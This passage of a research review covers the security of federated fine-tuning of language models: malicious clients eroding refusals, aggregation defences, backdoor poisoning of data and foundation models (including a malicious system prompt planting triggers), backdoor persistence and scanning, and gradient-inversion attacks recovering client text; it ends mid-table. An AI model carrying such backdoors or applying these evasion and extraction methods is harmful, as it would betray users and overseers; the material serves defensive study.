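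The researchers then gave the model harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. The rule score in the table comes from matching patterns in the text of the answers, and the judge score comes from a language model trained to recognise unsafe answers. Both scores have a maximum of 100, and higher is safer. Usefulness is the average grade, out of 10, that another language model gave to answers to ordinary requests.

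| Malicious clients | Rule score | Judge score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 75.8 | 2.72 |
| 20% | 60.8 | 20.8 | 3.18 |
| 30% | 51.7 | 14.8 | 3.18 |
| 40% | 43.3 | 7.3 | 3.28 |
| 50% | 45.8 | 7.7 | 3.34 |

Two malicious clients lowered the judge score by 55 points, and adding three more lowered it by only another 13. Usefulness rose slightly, so an operator who tracked only that grade would have thought training was going well. When the honest clients used WildChat, another collection of conversations, usefulness fell from 4.17 to 3.78 with 20 per cent of clients malicious, but safety fell far more. All these grades are low, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the attack would affect the usefulness of a good assistant.

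The clients trained only 3.41 million adapter parameters, about 0.04 per cent of the model, but this was enough to change how the model responds to harmful requests.

An operator can detect this attack more easily than a backdoor because the test requests are public and detection doesn't require knowing a secret trigger. The operator still needs a baseline, because the honest data also affect safety. With WildChat and no malicious clients, the judge score was only 53.9. A low score also does not identify the clients responsible.

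It is less clear that the attack removed existing safety training. Tao and colleagues name their models without the word "Instruct", which the models' developers add to versions trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If they used the base versions, the model learned to refuse mainly from the honest clients' conversations, and the attack disrupted that learning. They also tested no share of malicious clients below 20 per cent, so the results do not show what one malicious client in ten could do.

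### How the older rules fared

Tao and colleagues repeated the experiment with robust aggregation and 30 per cent of clients malicious. They also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. The last three rows of the table show results for their own defence, which the next part explains.

| Rule | Llama, rule score | Llama, judge score | Qwen, rule score | Qwen, judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, no attack | 90.8 | 75.8 | 97.7 | 96.2 |
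| Plain mean | 51.7 | 14.8 | 60.8 | 44.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 | 11.4 | 60.4 | 43.5 |
| FoolsGold | 53.3 | 18.1 | 72.1 | 61.0 |
| FLAME | 52.5 | 18.5 | 77.9 | 61.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 20.6 | 72.9 | 59.0 |
| DnC | 60.0 | 16.9 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| Probe on final update | 84.4 | 66.0 | 69.0 | 56.7 |
| Probe on every step | 88.9 | 76.4 | 70.4 | 58.5 |
| Probe on shadow adapter | 91.9 | 77.1 | 97.9 | 96.9 |

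On Llama, the older defences barely helped. The trimmed mean scored slightly below plain averaging, and Multi-Krum recovered less than a quarter of the lost rule score. On Qwen, FoolsGold, FLAME, Multi-Krum and DnC raised the rule score by 11 to 20 points, and all four did better than two of the three versions of the new defence. The paper's conclusion that traditional defences fail when clients train adapters therefore fits its Llama results much better than its Qwen results.

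Distance rules can miss these updates partly because a malicious client trains normally, so its update has a normal size. The harmful part may also be small compared with the ordinary differences between clients. Suppose updates have 1,000 parameters, and each parameter varies independently among honest clients with a standard deviation of 1. Two honest updates are then about √2,000, or 44.7, apart. If unsafe data shift an update by 5 in one direction, it is about √2,025, or 45.0, from an honest one. The shift increases the distance by less than 1 per cent, even though it is five standard deviations in that direction.

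The updates do seem to differ in this way. When Tao and colleagues plotted changes to the B matrices in the model's first layer, the honest and malicious updates formed separate groups. But their method chose the plot's directions using labels that marked which updates were malicious. The plot shows that a separating direction exists, but a server without those labels would still have to find it.

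The design of the experiment put the older rules at a further disadvantage. The server combined only three updates per round, while Krum needs at least five to tolerate one attacker. With three updates and f = 1, the formula for Krum's score sums the distances to 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbours, which leaves nothing to compare. Drawing three clients from ten, of which three are malicious, also gives the following odds:

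| Malicious clients in the round | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 29.2% |
| One | 52.5% |
| Two or three | 18.3% |

The malicious clients were therefore in the majority in almost one round in five, and rules that assume an honest majority offer no protection in those rounds. A federation of ten organisations could include all ten in every round. Three malicious clients would then be within the limits of Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, but the experiment does not show how well these older rules would work under those conditions.

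### A probe that recognises harmful updates

The defence in *Safe-FedLLM* learns the separating direction from labelled examples. Before the federation starts, the researchers simulate honest and malicious clients and record the changes to the first layer's B matrices. They rescale each set of changes to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and train a simple classifier, or probe, on the result x:

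s = 1 / (1 + e^−(a · x + c))

The probe learns the vector a and the constant c, and s is its estimate of the probability that the update is malicious. The server gives suspicious clients less weight in the average. If the average weight in a round falls below 0.2, the server skips the round, which protects the model when most of the selected clients are malicious. The older rules in the comparison could not skip rounds.

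The simplest version checks each client's final update in each round. Another version checks every local step and keeps a running tally for each client. Both become less accurate as training proceeds, because the updates change along with the shared model while the probe stays the same. Tao and colleagues therefore fix the clients' weights after 20 rounds. A client could exploit this by behaving honestly for 20 rounds and then attacking, but they do not test this case.

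In the most successful version, each client also trains a second adapter, called a shadow adapter, which never enters the shared model and serves only for detection. Because it does not follow the changes in the shared model, the probe stays reliable. A client's weight is

(1 − ρ)⁷

where ρ is the share of its local steps that the probe flags. One flagged step in ten reduces the weight to 0.48, and five reduce it to 0.008. On Llama, this version detected more than 99 per cent of the malicious updates and wrongly flagged at most 0.6 per cent of the honest ones. It kept the rule score at 94.0 even when half the clients were malicious, because it judges each update separately and does not need an honest majority.

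The shadow adapter doubles graphics memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 GB. It also works only if malicious clients train it on the same data as their real adapter. A Byzantine client could train the shadow adapter on harmless conversations and the real one on unsafe answers, leaving nothing in the shadow adapter for the probe to detect. The results therefore apply to attackers who supply bad data but otherwise run the software as intended.

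Tao and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. All clients must start their adapters from the same random values the researchers used to train the probe, which may be hard to guarantee. A probe trained for one model may work poorly on another, so the operator has to train a new one for each model. The operator also needs labelled examples of malicious updates. In the experiments, the probe and the clients used different training examples from the same datasets, whereas a real attacker would choose its own data.

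### Averaging the two halves of an adapter

These rules also have to cope with LoRA's structure. As shown earlier, averaging the clients' B and A matrices separately does not give the average of their products BA. For n clients with equal weights, the product of the averages is

(1/n) Σᵢ Bᵢ · (1/n) Σⱼ Aⱼ = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ BᵢAⱼ

With ten clients, this is the average of 100 products. Only ten of them combine matrices from the same client. The other 90 combine one client's B with another client's A, although the two were never trained to work together. For two clients, the average of the products exceeds the product of the averages by

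¼ (B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

This difference is zero if all clients have the same A or the same B, which is why some variants of federated LoRA keep A fixed and train only B.

Robust rules also lose some of their guarantees here. The median is guaranteed to stay within the honest range for B and A separately, but not for their product, which is the change they make to the model. Suppose three honest clients hold the pairs (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (0.5, 2) for B and A, so that each client's product is 1. The median of the B values is 0.5 and the median of the A values is 1, so the server gets a product of 0.5. Taking the median of the products would have given 1.

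*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious client can exploit this gap with an attack called Gradient Assembly Poisoning, because matrices that pass separate checks can still have a harmful product. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the paper's text and results table give conflicting figures for one of the main models. Dong and colleagues recommend that the server also check the product, which takes extra computation.

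### Judging clients in groups

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that does examine the products. For each client, the server multiplies B by A and subtracts the product of the current shared matrices, which gives the change that the client's update would make to the model. The server then groups each client with those whose changes are most similar. Each group forms a single link that can join more than two clients, so the resulting network is a hypergraph.

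A small neural network on the server compresses each client's description, using information from that client's groups, and tries to reconstruct the groups from the result. A client gets a higher suspicion score ζ if the network reconstructs its links poorly or if its compressed description has changed since the previous round. The server multiplies the client's normal weight by e^(−ζ/τ), where τ controls how strict the defence is. With τ = 1, a client with a score of 5 counts about 2 per cent as much as an otherwise equal client with a score of 1.

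The test had five honest clients and two malicious ones. The malicious clients knew the shared model but not the honest clients' data, and they tried to make the model fail while keeping their change to it below a fixed size. The models were small versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, with about 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters. They sorted news articles into four topics and Yahoo! Answers questions into ten. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over 50 rounds.

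| Rule | News, Qwen | News, Llama | Yahoo, Qwen | Yahoo, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 85.7 | 89.2 | 54.1 | 62.5 |
| FoolsGold | 88.0 | 89.6 | 60.4 | 65.5 |
| FLTrust | 87.5 | 90.2 | 56.5 | 64.6 |
| Hypergraph defence | 89.0 | 91.4 | 61.1 | 66.5 |

The new defence was 0.7 to 7.0 points more accurate than the older rules, but never more than 1.2 points more accurate than the best of them. Li and colleagues do not report results for plain averaging under attack or for any run without an attack, so we cannot tell how much harm the attack could do or how much of it any of the rules prevented.

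The rules differed more clearly in the weights they gave to clients on the news task. The hypergraph defence reduced the weights of both malicious clients to almost zero and kept all five honest clients. FoolsGold also suppressed the attackers, but it excluded one honest client for most of the training. FLTrust gave malicious and honest clients overlapping weights, and Multi-Krum sometimes gave a malicious client a fifth of the total weight. Yet every rule scored within 3.3 points of the best on this task. The attack may have been too weak to reveal how much harm these mistakes could do.

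The server checks the product of each client's A and B matrices, but it averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately. The checks therefore do not cover products of matrices from different clients.

### Poisoned data at honest clients

All the defences described so far look for malicious clients. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, consider a federation in which the server and every client are honest, but outsiders have contaminated the training data. For example, a company that trains on its customers' conversations also trains on whatever a malicious customer writes. If malicious customers use several companies' services, every client in the federation may hold some poisoned examples.

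In the main experiments, 25 clients fine-tuned a language model to answer questions, and a tenth of each client's examples contained a backdoor. When a question contained the trigger, the model was supposed to add a sentence inviting the user to click on a malicious link. The four kinds of trigger included a set of unusual words, a particular sentence, and a biblical style of writing. Pairing each kind with each of four datasets gave 16 combinations.

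| Rule | Combinations in which the backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 13 of 16 |
| Krum | 12 of 16 |
| Median | 12 of 16 |
| Trimmed mean | 13 of 16 |
| ProtegoFed | 0 of 16 |

The older aggregation rules failed because every client's update pulled the model towards the backdoor, so there was no outlier to find and the middle of the updates contained the backdoor too. The rules did work in some cases. For example, the median cut the success rate of a biblical-style trigger from 99.3 to 9.1 per cent on one dataset, but the same trigger still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on two others.

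Without a defence, larger models were as vulnerable as small ones. On one dataset, the backdoor succeeded 80 per cent of the time in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 98 per cent of the time in one with 70 billion. The attack worked even though the clients started from a capable model and changed few of its parameters, training only LoRA adapters of rank 4. The backdoor began to appear when about 2 per cent of the examples were poisoned and became strong at around 10 per cent.

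ProtegoFed removes the poisoned examples before training starts. It relies on the fact that examples with the same backdoor all teach the model the same response, so their gradients resemble one another. The procedure has five steps:

1. Each client computes a separate gradient for every example, using only a B matrix in the model's last layer.
2. It applies a transform that describes each gradient as a mixture of slow and fast patterns, much as image compression does. Backdoors tend to show up in the slow patterns.
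3. It sorts the examples into groups and sends the server the average of the largest group.
4. The server sorts these averages in the same way, combines those in the largest group, and returns the result to the clients as a reference point.
5. Each client sorts its examples again with the reference point among them, and keeps only the group that contains it.

The reference point helps clients that could not identify the poisoned examples alone. If 70 per cent of a client's examples are poisoned, its largest group is the poisoned one. Zhao and colleagues tested a federation in which 60 per cent of the clients had this much poisoned data, half of them poisoned by one attacker and half by another. Clients found 11 per cent of the poisoned examples without the reference point and 99 per cent with it. The reference point worked because the two groups of poisoned clients had different averages,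 so the clean clients still formed the largest group.

In the main experiments, ProtegoFed found 92 to 100 per cent of the poisoned examples and reduced the backdoor's success to zero in all 16 combinations. Accuracy on clean questions stayed close to that of the undefended model. When no data was poisoned, the filter lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points. It fails if poisoned examples outnumber clean ones at every client, although an attack on that scale would probably harm the model's normal answers and attract attention.

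The choice of matrix mattered a great deal. On one dataset, clients found only 28 per cent of the poisoned examples when they used a B matrix from the first layer instead of the last, and 37 per cent when they used the last layer's A matrix. A may have done poorly because LoRA starts B at zero, so A has no effect on the model's output at first and its gradient is zero whatever the example. The finding about layers contrasts with *Safe-FedLLM*, whose probe works on the first layer, but that defence looks for unsafe answers across a client's data rather than a backdoor in single examples, and neither study tests the other's attack.

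In ProtegoFed, each client filters its own examples, so the method cannot stop a client that wants to keep poisoned data. If neither the clients nor their data sources can be trusted, the federation would need a second defence on the server. Zhao and colleagues report that their filter works together with existing server-side defences.

### Open membership

The language-model experiments above simulate federations of 7 to 25 clients with fixed membership, using models released in 2024 or earlier. None took place in an open training run, which anyone on the internet with suitable hardware can join. Such a run would be harder to defend. One attacker could register enough clients to form a majority, which defeats Krum and the median. A distrusted client could leave and rejoin under a new name, which would make the client histories used by the hypergraph defence and FoolsGold much less useful.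 ProtegoFed would depend on strangers to clean their own data.

Checks that judge each update on its own would be less vulnerable to a malicious majority. The probe in *Safe-FedLLM* is the closest example, but its most reliable version depends on clients training the shadow adapter honestly, and that assumption is least justified in an open run. The operator can still test the shared model's refusals after every round and restore an earlier version if they get worse. This limits the damage without identifying the attacker, but it does not help against a backdoor whose trigger the operator does not know.

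## What if the foundation model is compromised before federated training begins?

Even if every client is honest, federated training can produce a backdoored model if the starting model already has a backdoor. The attacker can tamper with a pretrained model before the federation adopts it, or with a model that generates training data, without joining the training. Most federated defences are designed for other attackers. For example, *FedSurrogate*, a 2026 defence, assumes that malicious clients are the source of the backdoor, that most clients are honest and that nobody has compromised the server.

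### Inherited weights

Organisations that fine-tune a model together usually download it from a public hub, sometimes along with add-ons. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, which users often merge into a base model after only a quick check. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker can train a single backdoored adapter and fuse it with many useful ones without further training. Once a user merges such an adapter, the backdoor is part of the model's ordinary weights.

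Suppose the clean model has parameters w and the attacker publishes w + b, where b is the change that creates the backdoor. Each client k starts from w + b, trains on clean data and sends the difference Δₖ. If R is the server's combining rule, the new model is

w_new = w + b + R(Δ₁, …, Δₙ)

The aggregation rule R never receives b, the attacker's change to the starting parameter. With a clean parameter w = 1.0, b = 0.5 and honest updates of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11, the mean and the median are both 0.10. Either rule moves the parameter from 1.50 to 1.60, which still includes the attacker's 0.5. Krum would not remove b even if clients sent whole models instead of differences, because b is the same in every model and cancels out when the server measures the distances between them.

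Honest training might weaken a backdoor in the foundation model, as it does when a client has planted one. With LoRA, however, the pretrained weights stay frozen, so the clients cannot overwrite the backdoor. Their adapter would have to learn a change that cancels it, and training on examples without the trigger does little to produce that change.

### Poisoned synthetic data

The other route runs through a foundation model that generates training data for a smaller shared model:

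1. The attacker adds a malicious system prompt (standing instructions that come before any request) to the language model that the server will use. The prompt describes a trigger and a wrong label, and gives a few examples.
2. The server asks the model for training data. Some of the examples it gets back contain the trigger and the wrong label. For images, the language model writes the prompts for an image generator.
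3. The server trains the shared model on these data and sends it to the clients, so every client starts with the backdoor.
4. The clients train on their own clean data and return their updates, which the server combines.
5. In some systems, the server then uses distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of others. It trains the combined model to match the clients' average predictions on the synthetic data.

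The last step can renew the backdoor in every round. The clients' models already give triggered examples the wrong label, so the server trains the shared model to do the same. A robust rule that filters the updates in step 4 runs too early to prevent this. Applying a robust rule to the predictions would not help either, because most clients still have the backdoor. If four clients give the attacker's label a probability of 0.9 and a fifth, which has lost the backdoor, correctly gives it 0.1, the median is still 0.9.

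Li and Wang (2024), in *Assessing Robustness, Privacy, and Fairness in Federated Learning Integrated with Foundation Models*, argue that this kind of attack could reach every client in a large federation and evade filters that look for outliers. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiments. It also suggests that a single malicious client could compromise a shared language model through its own queries. But a malicious prompt affects only the answers produced with it in context, so the server would have to combine several clients' prompts in one query or give the resulting data to every client.

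### Success rates in simulated federations

The experimental evidence comes from three papers by one group. In all three, GPT-4 wrote the text data or the prompts for the image generator DALL-E, and the clients trained much smaller models, DistilBERT for text and ResNet-18 for images. Each synthetic dataset had 10,000 examples, with a nominal poisoning rate of 20 per cent.

*Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the poisoned data only to initialise the shared model. *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024) also used the poisoned data for distillation in every round. The table shows the percentage of triggered inputs that the models gave the attacker's label after 50 rounds with IID client data. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

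| Data | Setting | Use of synthetic data | No attack | One malicious client | Poisoned synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Cross-device | Initialisation | 22.3 | 65.8 | 99.8 |
| Film reviews | Cross-silo | Initialisation | 42.1 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| News | Cross-device | Initialisation | 1.2 | 7.5 | 93.8 |
| News | Cross-silo | Initialisation | 0.7 | 98.9 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-device | Initialisation | 8.1 | 6.0 | 74.4 |
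| CIFAR-10 | Cross-device | Both | 3.9 | 4.0 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-silo | Both | 2.0 | 40.6 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-silo | Both | 0.3 | 63.9 | 87.3 |

Accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to that of models trained without an attack. The new attack's advantage was largest in cross-device federations, where the server rarely selects any particular malicious client. On text in cross-silo federations, one malicious client did about as well as the new attack. Both attacks look more effective than they are on the film reviews, because the trigger already produced the attacker's label up to 42 per cent of the time in unattacked models.

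The client attacks in these comparisons were also fairly weak. In the 2023 experiments, the malicious client did not scale up its update. In the 2024 experiments, Li and colleagues amplified it by 300 per cent, but full model replacement with ten clients per round requires amplifying it tenfold.

*Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2023) tested clients with different model architectures. These clients share predictions on a public synthetic dataset instead of sharing parameters. With non-IID data, poisoning that dataset gave attack success rates of 72 to 86 per cent in cross-device federations. In cross-silo federations, the rates ranged from 20 per cent on news to 87 per cent on CIFAR-10. On news, an attack by a malicious client succeeded 42 per cent of the time.

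A more serious flaw in that paper's comparison is that the researchers added triggered examples with correct labels to the public dataset to help the malicious client. Every client trained on these first, which probably taught the models to ignore the trigger. In one film-review test where all clients used the same architecture, triggered inputs got the attacker's label 38 per cent of the time without an attack and 0.2 per cent with a malicious client.

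Nobody outside this group appears to have replicated the experiments. *Federated Large Language Models*, a survey by Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), describes the attacks and criticises current backdoor research for "strong attack assumptions and limited experimental scopes". It mentions client authentication as a protection that such studies overlook, but authentication would not stop this attack because the clients are genuine.

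In all these tests, the compromised foundation model was GPT-4 following malicious instructions. None of the three papers starts federated training from a large language model with tampered weights. They test attacks inherited through the initial weights only on small models that the researchers trained on poisoned data.

### Defences during and after training

Only the 2024 paper tested defences. The table shows its results for cross-silo federations with IID data, along with those of a later defence from *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration* (Bi and Li, 2024). "Lost" is the fall in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

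| Defence | CIFAR-10 success (%) | CIFAR-10 lost | News success (%) | News lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | – | 76.1 | – |
| Norm clipping | 72.4 | 3.1 | 71.3 | 2.1 |
| Norm clipping with noise | 80.2 | 15.3 | 40.3 | 11.5 |
| Krum | 93.4 | 1.7 | 75.2 | 1.1 |
| ClippedClustering, SignGuard, RFOUT | 92.8 | 0.0–0.5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pruning | 84.8 | 0.6 | 37.8 | 0.3 |
| Activation limits (Bi and Li) | 4.7 | 3.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

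Krum and the other three filters made almost no difference, as the argument about outliers predicts. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, Krum also lowered accuracy by 44 points, although Li and colleagues say they tuned every defence to keep the loss within 10. Pruning is applied after training and removes neurons that clean data rarely activate, since a backdoor may depend on them. It halved the attack's success rate on news data with almost no loss of accuracy, but elsewhere usually left it above 60 per cent.

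Bi and Li's method limits the values inside a network because triggered inputs tend to produce unusually large ones. If clean inputs give a neuron values of up to 3 and triggered ones give it 9, a limit of 3 removes much of the backdoor's effect. The server does not know which inputs are clean, so it lowers the limits as far as it can while keeping the model's outputs on the synthetic data close to what they were. It keeps the limits secret until training ends so that malicious clients cannot adapt to them.

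Across 16 settings, the defence reduced the attack success rate to between 2 and 23 per cent and lowered accuracy by at most 4.7 points. Bi and Li tested only ResNet-18 image models and did not try an attacker who deliberately keeps the internal values small. Li also co-wrote the attack papers, and the study's figures for the older defences are the same as in those papers, so it is not an independent check on the threat.

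### How much survives honest fine-tuning

In the 2023 experiments, text backdoors planted only at initialisation still worked 94 to 99.8 per cent of the time after 50 rounds of honest training, and image backdoors worked 74 to 79 per cent of the time. In the 2024 paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, by contrast, the success rate fell to about 10 per cent when Li and colleagues poisoned only the initial data and distilled on clean data. When they poisoned only the distillation data, the success rate took 40 rounds to exceed 80 per cent.

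The image backdoor may have faded in one study and not the other because the triggers and training setups differed. In the 2024 test, all ten clients trained in every round and the server also trained on clean synthetic data. In the 2023 test, only 15 of 100 clients trained per round and there was no distillation. An inherited backdoor in a small image model can therefore fade much as a client's backdoor does, unless something renews it.

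Evidence on larger language models comes from fine-tuning outside a federation. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that clean training almost erased simple backdoors. Their success rate fell to zero in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and to below 5 per cent in a Llama model with 1 billion. Backdoors that the attacker had optimised to last survived the same training.

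Training on an unrelated task may leave more of the backdoor in place. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as a trigger to make a model reveal its system prompt. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news, the backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model classified 91.55 per cent of articles correctly, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

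Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), three backdoors designed to persist had success rates of 21, 74 and 37 per cent after clean fine-tuning, and 22, 76 and 36 per cent after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The learning rate can matter more than the number of training steps. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), a backdoor stayed almost fully effective through 25 passes over clean data at low learning rates, but a rate about three times higher weakened or removed it. Clients who use low learning rates to preserve a pretrained model's abilities may therefore keep its backdoor as well.

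### Checks before training starts

Ordinary capability tests are of little use for detecting a backdoor in a foundation model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data of models that turn requests into computer commands and have up to 4 billion parameters. One of its two poisoning methods produced backdoors that survived an entire clean post-training process in the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter models. On a standard test set without the trigger, the poisoned models never produced the malicious command.

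Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scans a suspect model for the trigger itself. It samples text from the model without a prompt, in the hope that the model has memorised its poisoned training examples and will reproduce the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner with a true rate of 20 per cent would still raise no false alarms in about one such test in 18.

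The scanner is better suited to triggers that are fixed strings than to triggers that depend on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the sampling step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

Other methods work without finding the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple classifiers reading a model's activations have detected when deliberately backdoored test models were about to misbehave, and a form of adversarial training has made backdoors easier to remove. Neither method can certify that a model is clean.

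Synthetic data are easier to inspect than weights. If a fifth of the examples in nine out of ten classes are poisoned, 18 per cent of the dataset is poisoned. A random sample of 20 examples then has a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.82²⁰) of including at least one poisoned example, and a person would probably notice a dog labelled as an aeroplane. If only 5 per cent of the examples in those classes are poisoned, the chance falls to 60 per cent, so the operator would need to check more examples. At that rate, the attack still succeeded about 75 per cent of the time in one of the image experiments by Li and colleagues. None of the three attack papers tests this kind of check.

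Checking the starting model also avoids the conflict between robustness and privacy that affects checks on updates. Every client receives the model, so any client can scan it, and secure aggregation can stay on throughout training. The federation must repeat the scan if it later merges a downloaded adapter or replaces the base model.

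## Do privacy attacks and protections carry over to foundation models?

Keeping individual updates hidden matters even more when clients fine-tune a language model, because an honest-but-curious server can often recover text from an update more reliably than images. This was not obvious at first because early attacks on text, like the image attacks described earlier, adjusted a random guess until it produced the right gradient. That method works poorly on text because tokens (words or parts of words) come from a fixed list, with no intermediate values for the search to pass through.

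LAMP, a 2022 attack of this kind, used a language model to steer the search towards plausible sentences. On GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, its ROUGE-1 score was 73 out of 100 for a single short sentence but only 9 for a batch of eight. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap between the recovered words and the original ones. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) reports these figures alongside a new attack that scored 100 in both cases. DAGER tests candidates one by one instead of searching. This is feasible for text because GPT-2's vocabulary has only 50,257 tokens, whereas a server cannot test every possible photograph.

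### Testing every token in the vocabulary

A language model represents each token as a vector whose length is the model's hidden dimension. Each attention layer multiplies these vectors by several matrices, including one called the query projection. As in the fully connected layers discussed earlier, each column of this matrix's gradient is a weighted sum of the layer's input vectors, which represent the tokens in the batch. The server doesn't know the tokens or the weights in these sums, but it can check whether a particular token is consistent with the gradient.

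Suppose the hidden dimension is 3 and the batch has two tokens, with vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). One column of the gradient might be twice the first vector plus the second, which is (2, 1, 3). Another might be the first minus the second, which is (1, −1, 0). In both columns the third number is the sum of the other two, as it is in any linear combination of the two vectors. The server therefore checks each token in the vocabulary against this rule. A token with the vector (1, 0, 1) passes, while one with (1, 1, 0) fails because its third number is 0 rather than 2.

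If the batch had three tokens with independent vectors, their mixtures would fill the three-dimensional space, and every token in the vocabulary would pass. The test therefore works only when the batch has fewer tokens than the hidden dimension, which is 768 for the base version of GPT-2 and 4,096 for Llama 2 7B. Below that limit, a wrong token almost never passes, at least in exact arithmetic.

The server still has to put the tokens in order. GPT-2 and Llama are decoders, which read from left to right, so the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. DAGER uses this as follows:

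1. It tests the whole vocabulary against the gradient of the first attention layer, which gives a list of candidate tokens.
2. It treats each candidate as the start of a sentence, computes the vector that would enter the second attention layer, and tests that vector against the second layer's gradient.
3. It extends each surviving start by every candidate token, tests again, and repeats until no sentence can grow any further.

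In one example with a batch of 32 sentences (391 tokens), the first layer narrowed the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second layer left exactly the 32 correct ones. The server follows the protocol throughout. It needs the model and one client's gradient, but not the labels, the sentence lengths or the topic of the text.

### Where exact recovery breaks down

The table shows ROUGE-1 scores from Petrov and colleagues on three sets of short texts: example sentences from linguistics (CoLA) and two collections of sentences from film reviews (SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes). BERT is an encoder, a model in which every position depends on the whole sentence.

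| Model | Hidden dimension | Batch size | CoLA | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 32 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 64 | 100 | 92.9 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 128 | 30.3 | 13.7 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 64 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 128 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 99.7 |
| BERT | 768 | 4 | 94.0 | 95.6 | 66.8 |
| BERT | 768 | 8 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 37.1 |

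Against GPT-2, DAGER fails first on Rotten Tomatoes, which has the longest sentences, because the number of tokens matters, not the number of examples. It fails much earlier against BERT because the server cannot build sentences one token at a time in an encoder. The server has to try whole sentences instead, and DAGER stops after 10 million combinations.

Several factors that protected images give text little or no protection. Larger image networks were harder to attack, but a larger language model usually has a larger hidden dimension and so exposes more text. Trained image models leaked less than untrained ones, but fine-tuning GPT-2 for two epochs before the attack made almost no difference. The attack also worked against FedAvg, still scoring 95.4 when a GPT-2 client trained on 16 reviews for ten epochs in batches of four, though the score fell to 84.2 at five times the learning rate.

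The FedAvg result holds because the vectors entering the first layer stay the same while the client trains, so every step adds mixtures of the same vectors. But the limit applies to all the text a client processes before it reports, and 16 reviews is very little text. A client with 500 examples of 30 tokens each has 15,000 tokens, far above Llama's limit of 4,096. The server could not rebuild the sentences from that client's update. It might still learn which words occurred, because the inputs to Llama's first layer do not depend on position, so a repeated word counts only once toward the limit at that layer.

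The headline figure of 128 examples also refers to single sentences, whereas eight passages of 512 tokens would reach Llama's limit. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but many developers fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step separately, so the resulting update need not be a mixture of the input vectors.

### Longer texts and noisy gradients

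Two attacks from 2026 address DAGER's weak points, again with an honest-but-curious server that sees a single client's update. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) targets long texts and large batches, where the gradient nearly fills the whole space and DAGER's yes-or-no test accepts too many candidates. An attention layer has several parallel parts called heads, each with its own slice of the gradient. SOMP scores every token by how well it fits the slices of all the informative heads and keeps the highest-scoring tokens.

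SOMP builds many candidate sentences from these tokens, favouring fluent ones. It then computes the gradient that each sentence would produce and searches for a small set whose gradients add up to the one the client sent. This search separates texts that DAGER tends to merge. In one published example, DAGER mixed up two film reviews and output that a sequel had a "lack of money", while SOMP correctly recovered the original phrase, "lack of choreography".

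Li and Li tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and report the largest gains on film reviews of up to 512 tokens. They still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128 but do not claim exact recovery at that size. Their method has no guarantee.

If a client adds even a little noise to its gradient, the correct tokens no longer fit exactly, and DAGER rejects them. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces this exact test with a measure of distance. It starts from a random vector, moves it closer to the space of possible mixtures in each of the first 15 layers, and then picks the nearest real token. A correct token that noise has pushed slightly out of place can still be the nearest.

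The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model from 2025, with sequences of 16 tokens. The column headings give the standard deviation of the noise added to every gradient value.

| Batch size | No noise | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
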